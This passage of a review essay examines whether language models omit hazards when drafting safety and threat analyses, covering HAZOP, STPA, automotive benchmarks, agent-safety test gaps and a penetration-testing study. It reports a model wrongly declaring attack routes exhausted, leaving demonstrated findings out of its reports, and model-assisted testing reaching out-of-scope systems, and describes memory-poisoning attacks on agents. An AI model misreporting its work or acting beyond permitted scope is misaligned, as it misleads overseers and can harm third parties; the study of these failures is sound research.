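Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave the same drawing and the same prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and Gemini. Each model filled in worksheets dozens of pages long, which Lee and colleagues compared with a worksheet that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86 percent on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

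F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score measured how similar the models' worksheets were to the experts' worksheet, so it doesn't establish good recall. When Lee and colleagues examined what the scenarios meant, they found that only 19 to 37 percent were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. Even if 37 percent of those were valid, that would be fewer than 13.

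HAZOP worksheets repeat the same few words, which may explain the gap. A row that wrongly blames a closed valve for too much flow would look very much like a correct row that blames it for too little. An audit reviewer therefore can't judge a list by how professional it looks. Neither figure gives the share of the experts' scenarios that the models found.

The models' safeguards also leaned heavily towards procedures, meaning things for people to do, rather than changes to the equipment. For the calendar agent, a procedure would correspond to an instruction to be discreet, while an equipment change would correspond to stopping `list_events` from returning the titles of private events. Auditors working from a list of procedures might test whether the agent obeys the instruction without ever asking why it needs the titles.

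Two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium took up the same problem. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) used worked examples and step-by-step prompting to get a model to produce a HAZOP of a portable water production system. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Coverage is the right thing to check, but to judge it, reviewers must notice what is missing from a worksheet they have just read. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compared models' hazard analyses and safety goals with those of experienced engineers, which depends less on the reviewer's memory.

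### An engineer at every step

*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a workflow meant to avoid the faults of free prompting. In the institute's tool, an engineer writes a short description of the system and the model derives requirements from it. The engineer corrects these requirements before the model proposes hazards. The model works through hazard categories based on safety standards, and the engineer removes duplicates, flags irrelevant entries and refines the list.

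An abstract with the same title reports a trial on a limited case from manufacturing. The workflow produced better hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took experts less effort than the usual workshops, but its results were less complete than what experts produced without it. Of all the comparisons with engineers, this is the most direct evidence that a model-assisted list omits hazards that people would include. The abstract doesn't give the size of the gap. Much of the engineer's work on the proposed hazards is also removing entries, which doesn't make the list more complete.

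Recall can be high when the source document already contains the answers. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) measured how much of a reference STPA several models recovered from a given document. The task was to extract the system's components and combine them with their possible unsafe actions, which is largely mechanical. Recall rose quickly over one to four prompts, then levelled off at around 92 percent for all the models. The plateau suggests that more prompts would have recovered little of the remaining 8 percent, some of which could be due to errors in the reference answers.

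### SAFARI and 3,000 hazards from the car industry

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, a safety standard for the electronics in vehicles. It requires engineers to describe what could happen if a function goes wrong in a particular situation, then rate that event on three scales. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how often the situation arises, and controllability is how well the driver or others could avoid the harm. A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. An event below level A is labeled QM, for "quality management", and needs no special safety measures.

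*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 such analyses from industrial projects, all written by certified engineers in workshops. Two engineers reviewed each case separately and agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. They were reviewing existing text, and two engineers who each wrote an analysis from scratch would probably agree less often.

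Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases, among them GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model received a scenario and three worked examples, and its first task was to name the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. In a second condition, it also wrote out its reasoning before answering. Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the answers from 1 to 5 against the engineers' text, and Wu and colleagues rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1. On a sample of 180 outputs, Qwen3.6-Max's scores closely followed those of certified engineers, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.95.

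With worked examples alone, every model scored between 0.956 and 0.999 on identifying the persons at risk. The models described the causal chain that leads to the hazardous event poorly, with a best score of 0.200, or about 1.8 on the original five-point scale.

The high scores are also easier to get than they look, because the scenario description already includes the other traffic participant, such as a cyclist, and whether anyone is in the driver's seat. A model can get most of the persons at risk by repeating its input. Even so, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score dropped to 0.680 when it had to write out its reasoning.

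Wu and colleagues read representative errors from this first task and found that models often identified the malfunction but left out the circumstances, typically bends in the road, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and the position of surrounding traffic. In one case, a car travels at 40 km/h on an urban road, 33 metres behind another car doing 20 km/h. The engineers wrote that the car unexpectedly generates drive force on a downhill urban road and hits the vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle ahead.

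The missing distance matters because at those speeds the gap closes in about six seconds, or sooner if the car accelerates, and that time largely determines whether the driver can react. The slope is a less fair test because there is no hill in the scenario as Wu and colleagues print it. The model may have lost marks for not guessing something the engineers knew from elsewhere. But the printed scenario doesn't specify a straight road either, so the model added that detail itself.

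#### The malfunction comes with the question

All 3,000 cases concern the same malfunction, a car that produces drive force or torque when it shouldn't. Each model's input includes this malfunction and the hazard it creates for the whole vehicle. Wu and colleagues kept the malfunction the same so that they could study how models reason about different scenarios. An engineer who starts without a list of malfunctions has to think of unwanted drive force, and also of brakes that don't release and steering that locks. SAFARI doesn't test whether a model would think of any of these.

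In the same test for the calendar agent, the model would be told that emails may disclose too much, given a description of Bob's meeting and the medical appointment, and asked who could be harmed. A good answer would not show that the model would have listed the leak unprompted. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs*, which introduced the laboratory tests that Radpour discusses, also uses prepared situations (404 in total). Such tests are easier to score than an open request for hazards, which may be why they are more common.

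SAFARI does show what a hazard entry can leave out, and these omissions can also spoil an audit. For example, a model might list "the agent reveals private information by email" without giving the circumstances. A tester might then write a test in which a colleague asks the agent about the user's medical appointments. The agent refuses and passes, but it would reveal an appointment without being asked when explaining why a meeting has moved. The test misses this hazard even though it is on the list.

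#### Ratings that take hazards off the list

In the second task, Wu and colleagues had nine models rate each event under two conditions, making 18 set-ups. They scored the ratings with macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each level so that rare levels count as much as common ones. For comparison, they wrote a few fixed rules, one of which assigns the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved.

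| Rating | Fixed rules | Best model | Set-ups that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

Asking for written reasoning mostly made the ratings worse. Among events that the engineers placed at level A, B or C, the models wrongly rated 14.9 percent as QM when they answered directly and 41.0 percent when they reasoned first. For level C, the highest in the data, the share rose from 10.8 to 39.2 percent. Models also rated some events too high. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The model judged the situation nearly uncontrollable, which raised its rating from level B to level D.

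An audit team with more hazards than it has time to test will use ratings to decide which to drop. If a model does the rating, a hazard it wrongly rates as harmless will go untested, just as if the model had never listed it. Siddique cites earlier work by Collier and colleagues that found a similar split, in which models did adequately at creative hazard identification but struggled with numerical risk assessment.

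### How much do people miss?

All these comparisons use engineers' lists as the standard, but those lists also have gaps. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had three groups of seven students analyse a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students knew something about embedded software but had little experience of safety analysis. Each group used fault trees on one system, STPA on another, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each component could fail, on the third. A group had two hours for each analysis and ended with a joint list of safety requirements for the software.

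Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report a mean recall of 0.443 for STPA, 0.326 for FMEA and 0.231 for fault trees. They divided the number of requirements found with each technique by the total found with all three. These figures add up to exactly 1, which can happen only if no requirement was on two lists, or if the total counted a requirement again each time it appeared. If the total included repeats, three identical lists would each score 0.33, although none of them missed anything the others had. The figures therefore show that STPA produced the longest lists, but they can't be compared with a model's recall.

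Their measure of coverage is more useful here. For each technique, it gives the share of requirement types found, such as missing input, wrong output or missing feedback, out of all the types found in the experiment. STPA averaged 0.70, FMEA 0.60 and fault trees 0.30. Even with STPA, a group of seven people missed about three in ten of the types on average.

Professionals would presumably do better than students with two hours, but they also miss whole kinds of hazard. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a comparison by Leveson and colleagues on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the established process, which the aviation industry recommends, had omitted, particularly those involving software, human factors and operations. Systematic omissions are therefore not unique to language models.

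If the method used to write a reference list neglects human factors, a model's score against that list can't show whether the model neglects them too. The extra UCAs that ChatGPT found in the study by Qi and colleagues also show that a published expert analysis can be incomplete.

People may still have an advantage as a group. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) comes from research on how microbes cause cancer, but it includes a task much like listing hazards, in which models and experts each identified the limitations of published research. The models tended to raise the same limitations, while the experts generally raised different, complementary ones. Across all the long-answer questions, the models covered most of the key points in three experts' combined answers. So a single model can match or outperform a single expert,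 but adding a second model may still help less than adding a second expert.

In the same study, the human evaluator and some of the models missed different errors. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught a miscalculated percentage that the evaluator had found. Gemini 2.5 Pro found two errors that the evaluator had missed, GPT-5 found three, and GPT-5 Nano found one.

### Omissions that recur

Models have repeatedly had trouble with hazards that arise from several parts or conditions acting together. ChatGPT's answers about the water heater got worse as Diemert and Weber added parts, and its error about the inflow valve concerned the effect of one part on another. Kaya and colleagues found no systems thinking in either model. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), on medical devices, warns that models may miss rare, indirect and interaction-based scenarios, but it lists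 this as an open research problem and doesn't measure it.

Models also tend to leave out the circumstances and steps that lead to harm. SAFARI has the best evidence for this, and Siddique cites consistent reports from industry that models' hazard lists are often generic. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* also mentions generic failure descriptions and missing causal chains.

The leak to Bob's colleagues has all of these features. It required two tools, both of which worked as intended. A model with the weaknesses described here could list "unauthorised access to calendar data" and "email sent to the wrong person" and still miss the hazard that actually occurred, which came from using the two tools together.

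These findings may not carry over to agents. The studies deal with heaters, plants and vehicles, where much depends on physical quantities such as distance and flow. An agent's tools usually come with written descriptions, which are easier for a model to work from than a drawing of pipes. There is also no collection for agents comparable to the 3,000 reviewed industrial cases for cars, so security researchers have had to build their own references.

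Some of the models are also old. Diemert and Weber used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o. Results from Tetteh and colleagues suggest how much the choice of model matters. They ran their STPA tool on its own design and checked how many of the tool's governing principles the analysis recovered. A pair of strong Claude models recovered 18 of 21 principles for the analysis itself and all 8 for the system around it. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the 21 and 3 of the 8. These numbers are rough because a program counted them by looking for matching wording, but newer models may no longer make some of the omissions reported in older studies.

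### An experiment that would show whether omissions are systematic

When several studies find similar weaknesses, the omissions may be systematic. Proving this would require running the models repeatedly on the same system and scoring each run hazard by hazard.

The researchers would start with an agent that people have used long enough for things to go wrong. Several teams of experts would each list its hazards separately. The researchers would merge the lists and add hazards found in later testing or real incidents, since those don't depend on what the experts thought of. Before running any model, they would sort the hazards by kind, such as whether they involve one tool or several and whether there is an attacker. They would then give each model a description of the agent and ask it to list hazards, without supplying a malfunction. They would repeat this request many times, in several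 wordings.

Suppose the reference has 40 hazards and a model misses 30 percent of them in each run. If every hazard were equally likely to be missed and the runs were independent, the expected number missing from all of ten runs would be

40 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0002

If six hazards are missing from all ten runs, chance can't explain it. If the same six are missing under other wordings and from other companies' models, changing the prompt or the supplier won't help. And if most of the six are of one kind, the researchers can predict what the models will miss on a second agent and test that prediction.

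Comparing the lists also requires deciding when two entries describe the same hazard, which is difficult. An early version of the tool by Tetteh and colleagues compared entries by their identifiers and reported total disagreement between models that had used different names for the same controller. A later version compared words, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a method that compares meanings. Crude matching would therefore count hazards as missing when they had been listed in different words. People who don't know who wrote which list should check at least a sample of the matches.

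A model can also match more of the reference just by writing a longer list. In the tests by Tetteh and colleagues, models from five vendors produced between 45 and 183 UCAs per system, though some of that range may come from differences between the systems. The researchers could compare lists of equal length or report precision alongside recall.

Finally, the researchers also need to score the expert teams. To score a team fairly, they would have to remove the hazards that only that team had contributed, or it would get credit for agreeing with itself. They could then compare the combined list of five teams with the combined list of five runs. If the teams find the six hazards that the model keeps missing, an audit needs people to write their own list. If the teams miss them too, the audit will need another source for those hazards, such as incident reports.

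## What models miss in security analysis and in tests of agents

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a reference for agents from three published test sets. They worked out which rules an agent would need to pass all three, then looked for situations in which an agent with those rules still did something unsafe. They count each such situation as a gap in the tests.

### Unsafe tool calls that published tests leave out

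Agent-SafetyBench covers everyday tasks, AgentHarm covers harmful requests, and ToolSafety covers the misuse of online services. Chen and colleagues picked four environments from each, such as email or travel booking, each with its own tools. They note that developers often build test sets like these with a model's help and then have experts review them. An audit team that starts from a model's draft works in much the same way.

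Their program, SafeAudit, has five steps:

1. A language model reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and lists 25 patterns of failure. Each pattern has a user's goal, a chain of three to five tool calls, and a point where one call returns something ambiguous, outdated or misleading and a later call treats it as sound.
2. The model turns each pattern into 20 concrete requests, for a total of 500 new tests. It varies who the user is and how much they leave to the agent. One user might be a startup's finance chief running payroll, another a charity's treasurer paying out grants.
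3. For each case in the published test set, a model writes a rule starting with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" that would have prevented the failure.
4. The program picks the rule that makes the most published cases safe, sets those cases aside, picks the best rule for the rest, and continues until none are left. A person then removes rules that repeat one another. The email environment ended up with 12 rules.
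5. The program adds these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and reruns the new tests. After each rule, it drops the tests that a judge model now rates as safe.

The result is the uncovered rate:

uncovered rate = (new tests still unsafe under all the rules) / (all new tests)

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to forward the quarterly financials to "the billing head". The contact search returns two people, an employee and an outside contractor with a similar title. The agent picks the first result, the contractor, and sends confidential figures out of the company. As with the calendar agent's email to Bob's colleagues, there is no attacker and both tools work.

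Chen and colleagues compared SafeAudit with two simpler ways of getting tests from a model. One was a plain request for ways the agent could fail. The other, adapted from an earlier method called SIRAJ, went through a fixed list of risk categories such as data leaks and property loss. Each method produced 500 tests per environment. The table gives the average uncovered rate, in percent, over the 12 environments for agents built on three models.

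| Agent's model | Plain request | Risk categories | Tool chains (SafeAudit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.8 | 30.0 | 45.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.2 | 19.4 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7 | 17.0 | 19.0 |

The plain request did worse than SafeAudit in all 36 combinations of environment and model, while using the risk categories did better than SafeAudit in five. Most of the tests from the plain request were ones that the agent either already handled safely or passed once it had the rules from the published tests. A hurried audit team would probably type a plain request.

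Part of SafeAudit's lead comes from its prompt, though. In step 1, Chen and colleagues told the model to discard any pattern that a simple rule would block, and they later scored the tests on whether rules blocked them. The plain request did not include this instruction. A second comparison is less affected by this difference. Chen and colleagues sorted the remaining unsafe cases by how the error entered, where in the agent's work it occurred and what distinguished the right action from the wrong one, then checked which combinations the published tests already had. With the plain request, only about 32 percent of the email cases and 38 percent of the travel cases were new. SafeAudit had the highest share of new cases in 9 of the 12 environments.

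The uncovered rate is a share of the tests SafeAudit wrote, not of all hazards, and Chen and colleagues accept that the full space of unsafe situations has no limit. The rate also depends on the agent and the judge model. In five environments, it was between 6.6 and 13.4 percent for an agent running on GPT-5, and between 27.8 and 46.4 percent for one running on Qwen3-32B. Replacing the judge model with GPT-4.1 lowered the rate for email from 56.4 to 45.8 percent. Chen and colleagues' summary figure of more than 20 percent holds as an average, but the rate was lower in 17 of the 36 combinations.

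More tests helped only up to a point. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of tests from 10 to 100, the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off at a value that depended on the environment.

A model also wrote the tool-chain tests, so models can identify such failures when asked about chains of tool calls, even though the plain request fell short. But no expert listed hazards for the same agents, so the experiment can't reveal hazards that a person would have thought of and the model missed under every prompt.

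### No direct comparison with an expert's scope

Nobody appears to have published a study in which a model and an expert each draft a threat scope for the same agent and someone else checks what each left out. Such a study would settle whether models can be trusted to list an agent's hazards.

*ASTRIDE* addresses the task in question by presenting a platform that drafts threat models for agents from diagrams. Its developers used about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams with the threats already labelled, training the platform on most of them and keeping a sixth for testing, so the test answers came from the same process as the training answers. If that process never produces a hazard such as a late notice or a leaked appointment, a platform that also omits it can still get a perfect score.

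The remaining evidence comes from related work in which people did provide a reference. In one case, they attacked a computer network with and without a model's help.

### Forty penetration testers, with and without a model

In a penetration test, people attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by their level of experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use the coding agent Claude Code running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a network. Only the network's outer zone was reachable from outside, and the other zones lay behind it.

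Yu and colleagues accepted a finding only if recordings or logs proved that the tester had demonstrated it. Two experts separately rated each finding's severity, and a third helped settle disagreements.

People with the model did much better on average, making 15.3 findings compared with 5.6 for those without it. They had both more findings and a higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen people with the model reached the inner zones, compared with three without it. But the highest individual score was 158, by someone working without a model, compared with a best of 135 with one.

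For a threat scope, it matters more what each group found as a whole:

| Who found the weakness | Distinct findings |
|---|---|
| Both groups | 46 |
| Only people with the model | 58 |
| Only people without the model | 16 |

The group with the model found 104 weaknesses and the group without it found 62, with 46 found by both. If we treat the 62 as the reference list, the group with the model had a recall of 46/62, or 0.74. If we treat the 104 as the reference list, the group without the model had a recall of 46/104, or 0.44. Of the 16 weaknesses that only the group without the model found, the experts rated ten as High and one as Critical, so the assisted testers hadn't just ignored them as trivial. The overlap is also the starting point for estimating how many weaknesses both groups missed.

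The 16 findings may still be due more to one or two talented testers than to any blind spot in the model. Only three people without the model got past the outer zone, and one of them could have made many findings that nobody else was in a position to make. Yu and colleagues don't report how many people made each finding, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

#### The same way in

The routes that testers took are better evidence of a pattern. Of the 13 people who reached the inner zones with the model, 12 got in through the same web application, GoFinance. Two people without a model got in by exploiting the network's gateway, but nobody with the model did. Only one assisted tester's model tried the gateway, after the tester told it to. When that attempt failed, the model got in through GoFinance instead.

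Two successes are too few to prove much. If they were distributed at random among the 40 participants, both would be in the group without the model about 24 percent of the time. GoFinance may also have been the easiest way in. Even so, 20 people with different backgrounds used the same model, and nearly all who got inside used the same route. Twenty audits that start from the same model's draft could also converge.

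Yu and colleagues also ran the coding agent once without a person. It made 22 findings and scored 76, more than the average for either group, but never reached the inner zones. It kept working on SeaCMS, a different application where it was still making findings. One assisted tester had also got stuck there, but told the model to go back to GoFinance, which led to the inner zones. An agent can produce a long list of valid findings while missing a whole part of the system.

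The model's assessment that nothing was left to find was unreliable. It reported to one tester that the attempted routes were exhausted, but got inside after the tester asked it to keep looking more widely. Another tester accepted a similar assessment and stopped. An audit team should give equally little weight to a model's assessment of whether its list of hazards is complete.

After long sessions, the model left some weaknesses it had already demonstrated out of its written reports. Two testers recovered such results by asking it to check its records. A model that compiles a threat scope at the end of a long analysis could omit entries in the same way.

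This experiment differs from drafting a scope because penetration testers learn about the system by attacking it, while the author of a scope often works from a description. The experiment also covered only one network and one model configuration.

### Rebuilding attacks on four cars

*GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to drafting from a description. It asked models to produce attack graphs, diagrams of the steps an intruder could use to take over a car. The references were four attacks that security researchers had carried out and documented, on a Jeep Cherokee, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan Leaf and a BMW i3.

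Pi and colleagues built a library from 12,786 known software vulnerabilities and 140 documents about security incidents. For each of four cars, they removed the documents about the attack on that car, deleted the make and model from the request, and gave the language model a description of the car's electronics. Eight language models each tried each car ten times, for 320 runs in total.

They scored every graph in two ways. The stricter score treats the attack as a chain, so once a step fails, all later steps count as failed too. The largest part of that score is

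completeness = 60 × (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

where s is 1 for a valid step, 0.5 for a partly valid one and 0 for a broken one and everything after it. If a model gets every step of an eight-step attack right except the third, it earns 60 × 2/8 = 15 points out of 60. The other score gives credit for each correct step regardless of the steps before it, so it says more about omissions. On the strict score, the three proprietary models averaged 59.0 out of 100 and the five open-weight models 39.2. On the more lenient one, they averaged 64.1 and 48.8.

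The models' success varied far more between the stages of an attack. The figures below give the share of cases in which a judge model rated the stage valid or partly valid.

| Stage of the attack | Covered |
|---|---|
| Getting in | 95% |
| Gaining more privileges | 82.5% |
| Staying in after a restart | 60% |
| Communicating with the compromised system | 32.5% |
| Running the attacker's code | 15% |
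| Affecting the car's functions | 98.8% |

The models identified how such attacks begin and end but often missed the steps in between. All eight showed this pattern, which is the closest thing so far to a measurement of systematic omission. In the Jeep case, none of the 80 runs gave a fully correct answer for the step that keeps the attacker in the system. If each run independently had at least a 5 percent chance of doing so, all 80 would fail less than 2 percent of the time (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017).

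But the missing steps often depended on facts that no one could work out from the description. The Jeep step involved a particular folder in the car's file system, and one of the Nissan steps involved a fault in a software library that only Nissan's system used. A human expert who hadn't taken the unit apart would presumably have missed them too. Pi and colleagues conclude that these steps need reverse engineering or tests on the real system. The calendar agent's mailing-list address is the same kind of hazard.

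The Mercedes case looks more like a missing hazard. The real attack had two separate branches, one through the car's communication unit and one through the dashboard screen. GPT-5.2 found the way into the communication unit in all ten runs, but got from the screen to the car's internal network in only one. A different model would have helped with this omission, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the way into the screen's computer and from there to the internal network in all ten runs.

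The library of documents made almost no difference. The models averaged 46.6 on the strict score with it and 47.8 without it. A team therefore can't assume that a large collection of general security reports will fill the gaps in a model's draft. The result also raises a doubt about the test, because all four attacks are famous and the models may have read about them in training. Removing the names from the request makes recall harder but doesn't rule it out, so the scores may be higher than they would be for a new system.

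Pi and colleagues also found at least one made-up element, such as a vulnerability number that doesn't exist, in 76.9 percent of the graphs. The judge was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, one of the models tested, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash ranked the results similarly when they judged two of the four cases.

### A tool that outscored seven experts

The strongest evidence on the other side also comes from research on cars. Yang, Zhang and colleagues presented a tool called DefenseWeaver at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, in the paper *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*. A United Nations regulation requires carmakers to carry out TARA, which stands for threat analysis and risk assessment.

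DefenseWeaver takes a threat scenario, such as disabling the door locks, and a detailed description of the system, including its chips, software versions and connections. Ordinary code finds every route from the attacker's entry point to the target. One model-based agent then writes a small attack tree for each component on each route, a second joins the trees and checks that they fit together, and a third rates the risk. The underlying model is GPT-4, which Yang and colleagues trained further on more than 1,000 expert-vetted attack sub-trees.

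Seven security professionals drew attack trees for the same six systems: four car components, a drone and a ship's navigation display. At least four weeks later, they rated all the trees except their own on a scale of 1 to 4, without knowing that a model had produced some of them.

| Quality | DefenseWeaver | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Logical soundness | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of redundancy | 3.67 | 3.70 |
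| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Level of detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Fit with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |

DefenseWeaver took about 26 seconds per system, while the experts took about 36 minutes. Testers used its trees to find 11 attacks that worked on real cars, and the manufacturers have since fixed the flaws.

The experts also left things out. Two of the car components were similar-looking body control modules, which operate functions such as the door locks, but only one car's gateway had a debugging port. The experts treated the two systems too similarly and missed the port. DefenseWeaver listed it, and testers then used it to break in. This is direct evidence that a model can find a hazard that experienced people overlook. The port is also the kind of system-specific detail that the models in *GARAGE* could not supply.

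The two results are compatible because the tools had different information. The carmakers gave DefenseWeaver their own configuration models, while Pi and colleagues had to reconstruct the cars' electronics from public reports. Like the carmakers, people who audit an agent can often supply the agent's tool descriptions, code and permission settings.

None of the five ratings measures recall, however. A tree can be novel, detailed and accurate and still lack a branch. Yang and colleagues compared the tool with the average expert. They note that the seventh expert's trees added nothing to those of the other six, but they don't report a comparison with the six experts' combined trees, which would have been a better test of coverage.

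The user also has to supply the threat scenario, so the tool finds routes to a given goal but doesn't suggest other goals, as is usual with attack trees. Yang and colleagues propose using STRIDE to generate the scenarios automatically, but that would still leave out hazards such as a missed notice.

### Do models inherit the gaps in the literature?

Models learn about threats partly from what researchers have written, so if researchers have neglected some kinds of threat, models may neglect them too. This is an inference, since nobody has compared the threats that models list with those that the literature covers.

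In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) shows where the literature is thin by sorting 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 into a grid. The grid crosses seven layers of an agent system, from the underlying model to the rules for overseeing it, with four timescales, from attacks that work at once to effects that build up over many sessions or lie dormant until triggered. Some papers fit more than one cell, so there were 144 assignments.

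Only 9 of the 144, or 6.3 percent, fell in the grid cells for slow threats at the three upper layers: cooperation between agents, the supply of tools and software from outside, and oversight. These make up 6 of the grid's 28 cells, so an even spread would have put about 21 percent there. Chu rates the threats in these cells as the most severe. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests for effects that cross sessions or lie dormant.

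Chu sorted the papers alone, and a second person might have placed some differently, but the share stayed below 9 percent when Chu varied the assignments. Chu also included 26 recent papers with few citations because they covered neglected areas, which would tend to make the gap look smaller.

Some of the experiments fit the idea that models follow the literature. When Chen and colleagues made a plain request, most of the remaining unsafe cases for email and travel were of kinds already in the published tests. In *GARAGE*, the models did best on the BMW, whose attack had the most in common with other published attacks. Structured methods also tend towards familiar attacks. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* compared three that were weak on agentic behaviour, and all three identified the same two processes as targets for overloading, a classic kind of attack.

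There are reasons to doubt the inference. The number of papers is a poor measure of what a model has read, because one dramatic incident can lead to thousands of articles and posts. A model can also combine ideas that no single paper does, as DefenseWeaver apparently did when it proposed unlocking a car by interfering with one radio signal and relaying another. Human experts read the same literature, so they may have the same gaps.

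Researchers could test the inference by having models and experts list threats for an agent that has memory and works with other agents, then sorting both lists on Chu's grid. If, for example, 6 percent of the models' entries and 20 percent of the experts' entries fell in the neglected corner, the models' lists would have a gap that people could fill.

### Kinds of hazard that models may omit

The table below lists six kinds of hazard that are often suggested as ones models leave out. It counts a kind as measured only if someone compared a model's output with a reference and found that kind missing more often than other kinds, or more often than under another method. Only two of the six meet that standard, and neither measurement used an expert's threat scope for an agent.

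Chen and colleagues describe their users as benign or ambiguous, and many are. But their prompts also allow users who are under pressure or being manipulated, and include instructions to produce deceptive messages that imitate a trusted supplier. Because they don't report cases with and without an attacker separately, their results can't show that models miss attacker-free harm in particular.

Failures to act raise a similar problem. Chen and colleagues look for agents that skip a check, such as confirming that a transfer went through, among other failures, but they give no separate figures for skipped checks. Agents can also fail to act in other ways, such as not telling an attendee about a new time.

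Memory threats are hard to catch partly because of their timing. Chu describes an agent that reads a planted document during a web search, stores something from it, and acts on it weeks later in an unrelated session. The write to memory and the later read are both ordinary operations, so a test that covers only one session would miss the connection. This explains why tests overlook such threats, but a model could still list them.

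Harm to third parties happens. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with the model, or the model working for them, acted against systems outside the permitted scope, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. In a real engagement, those systems could have belonged to someone else. AgentHarm also includes requests to harass or defraud other people. None of these studies tests whether models leave out third parties when they list the harms an agent could cause by accident.

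| Kind of hazard | Example for the calendar agent | Evidence that models omit it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of safe tools | The calendar tool returns every detail and the mail tool passes one on | Chen and colleagues: a plain request exposed fewer uncovered failures than a prompt about tool chains | Measured against published tests |
| Steps that depend on details of one system | A meeting's address is a mailing list for the whole department | Pi and colleagues: all eight models often lost the middle stages of attacks | Measured for cars |
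| Harm without an attacker | A routine notice names a medical appointment | Included in the tests by Chen and colleagues, without separate results | Conjectured |
| Actions not taken | An attendee never hears that a meeting has moved | Skipped checks appear in the same tests, without separate results | Conjectured |
| Slow effects through memory | An agent with memory stores a planted instruction and follows it weeks later | Chu: few papers on the slow threats in the upper layers, and no benchmark for effects across sessions | Conjectured from the literature |
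| Harm to third parties | An email reveals why Bob, who never chose to use the agent, will be absent | No study of models' lists separates it | Conjectured |

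## Whether a structured method makes the list complete

In a structured method, an analyst or a program first lays out a frame, such as a table with a row for every action the agent can take. The analysis is finished only when every part of the frame has an entry, so the language model can't stop just because its list of hazards looks long enough. A list made this way can have relative completeness, which means that it covers everything in a stated model of the system. Anything missing from that system model will also be missing from the list.

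### Twelve slots or twenty

The user of Tetteh and colleagues' STPA tool starts with a short description of the system and some candidate control actions. The language model then writes a control structure, from which ordinary code creates slots for unsafe control actions (UCAs). Tetteh and colleagues call the result complete by construction. For each UCA, the code also adds a slot for a safety constraint, a rule that would prevent that UCA.

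Since there are four types of UCA, the number of slots is

slots = 4 × (control actions, counted separately for each controller)

The calendar agent has three tools. If each tool call counts as a control action, the code creates 3 × 4 = 12 slots. The user is also a controller and has two actions, instructing the agent by editing the calendar and confirming its proposals. Adding these gives 5 × 4 = 20 slots. The eight extra slots make room for hazards that start with the user. For example, the user may confirm a move without knowing that the notice will give the reason for it, or may never answer, leaving the two appointments to clash the next day.

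A language model can easily omit an action, which removes four slots from the table without leaving any blank cells to reveal the omission. The control structure drawn for this agent in the first section treats `list_events` as a source of feedback, which is a normal choice in STPA, so it gives the agent only two actions and eight slots. One of the four missing slots is for the agent failing to reread the calendar before it moves a meeting. If the user has booked something else for 3 p.m. in the meantime, the agent creates a new clash.

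One slot per combination is also too few for some actions. The excessive, insufficient and misdirected emails from the first section all belong in the slot for sending an email when that is unsafe. The code counts that slot as filled once one of them is entered. An engineer can add the others in the tool's interactive mode, but has to think of them.

A slot can even count as filled when the language model has produced nothing usable. DeepSeek V3's answers for eight slots broke off partway, and the tool entered "not applicable" in each so the run could finish. An auditor can trace these entries, but counting filled slots won't reveal them.

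### The frame depends on the model that draws it

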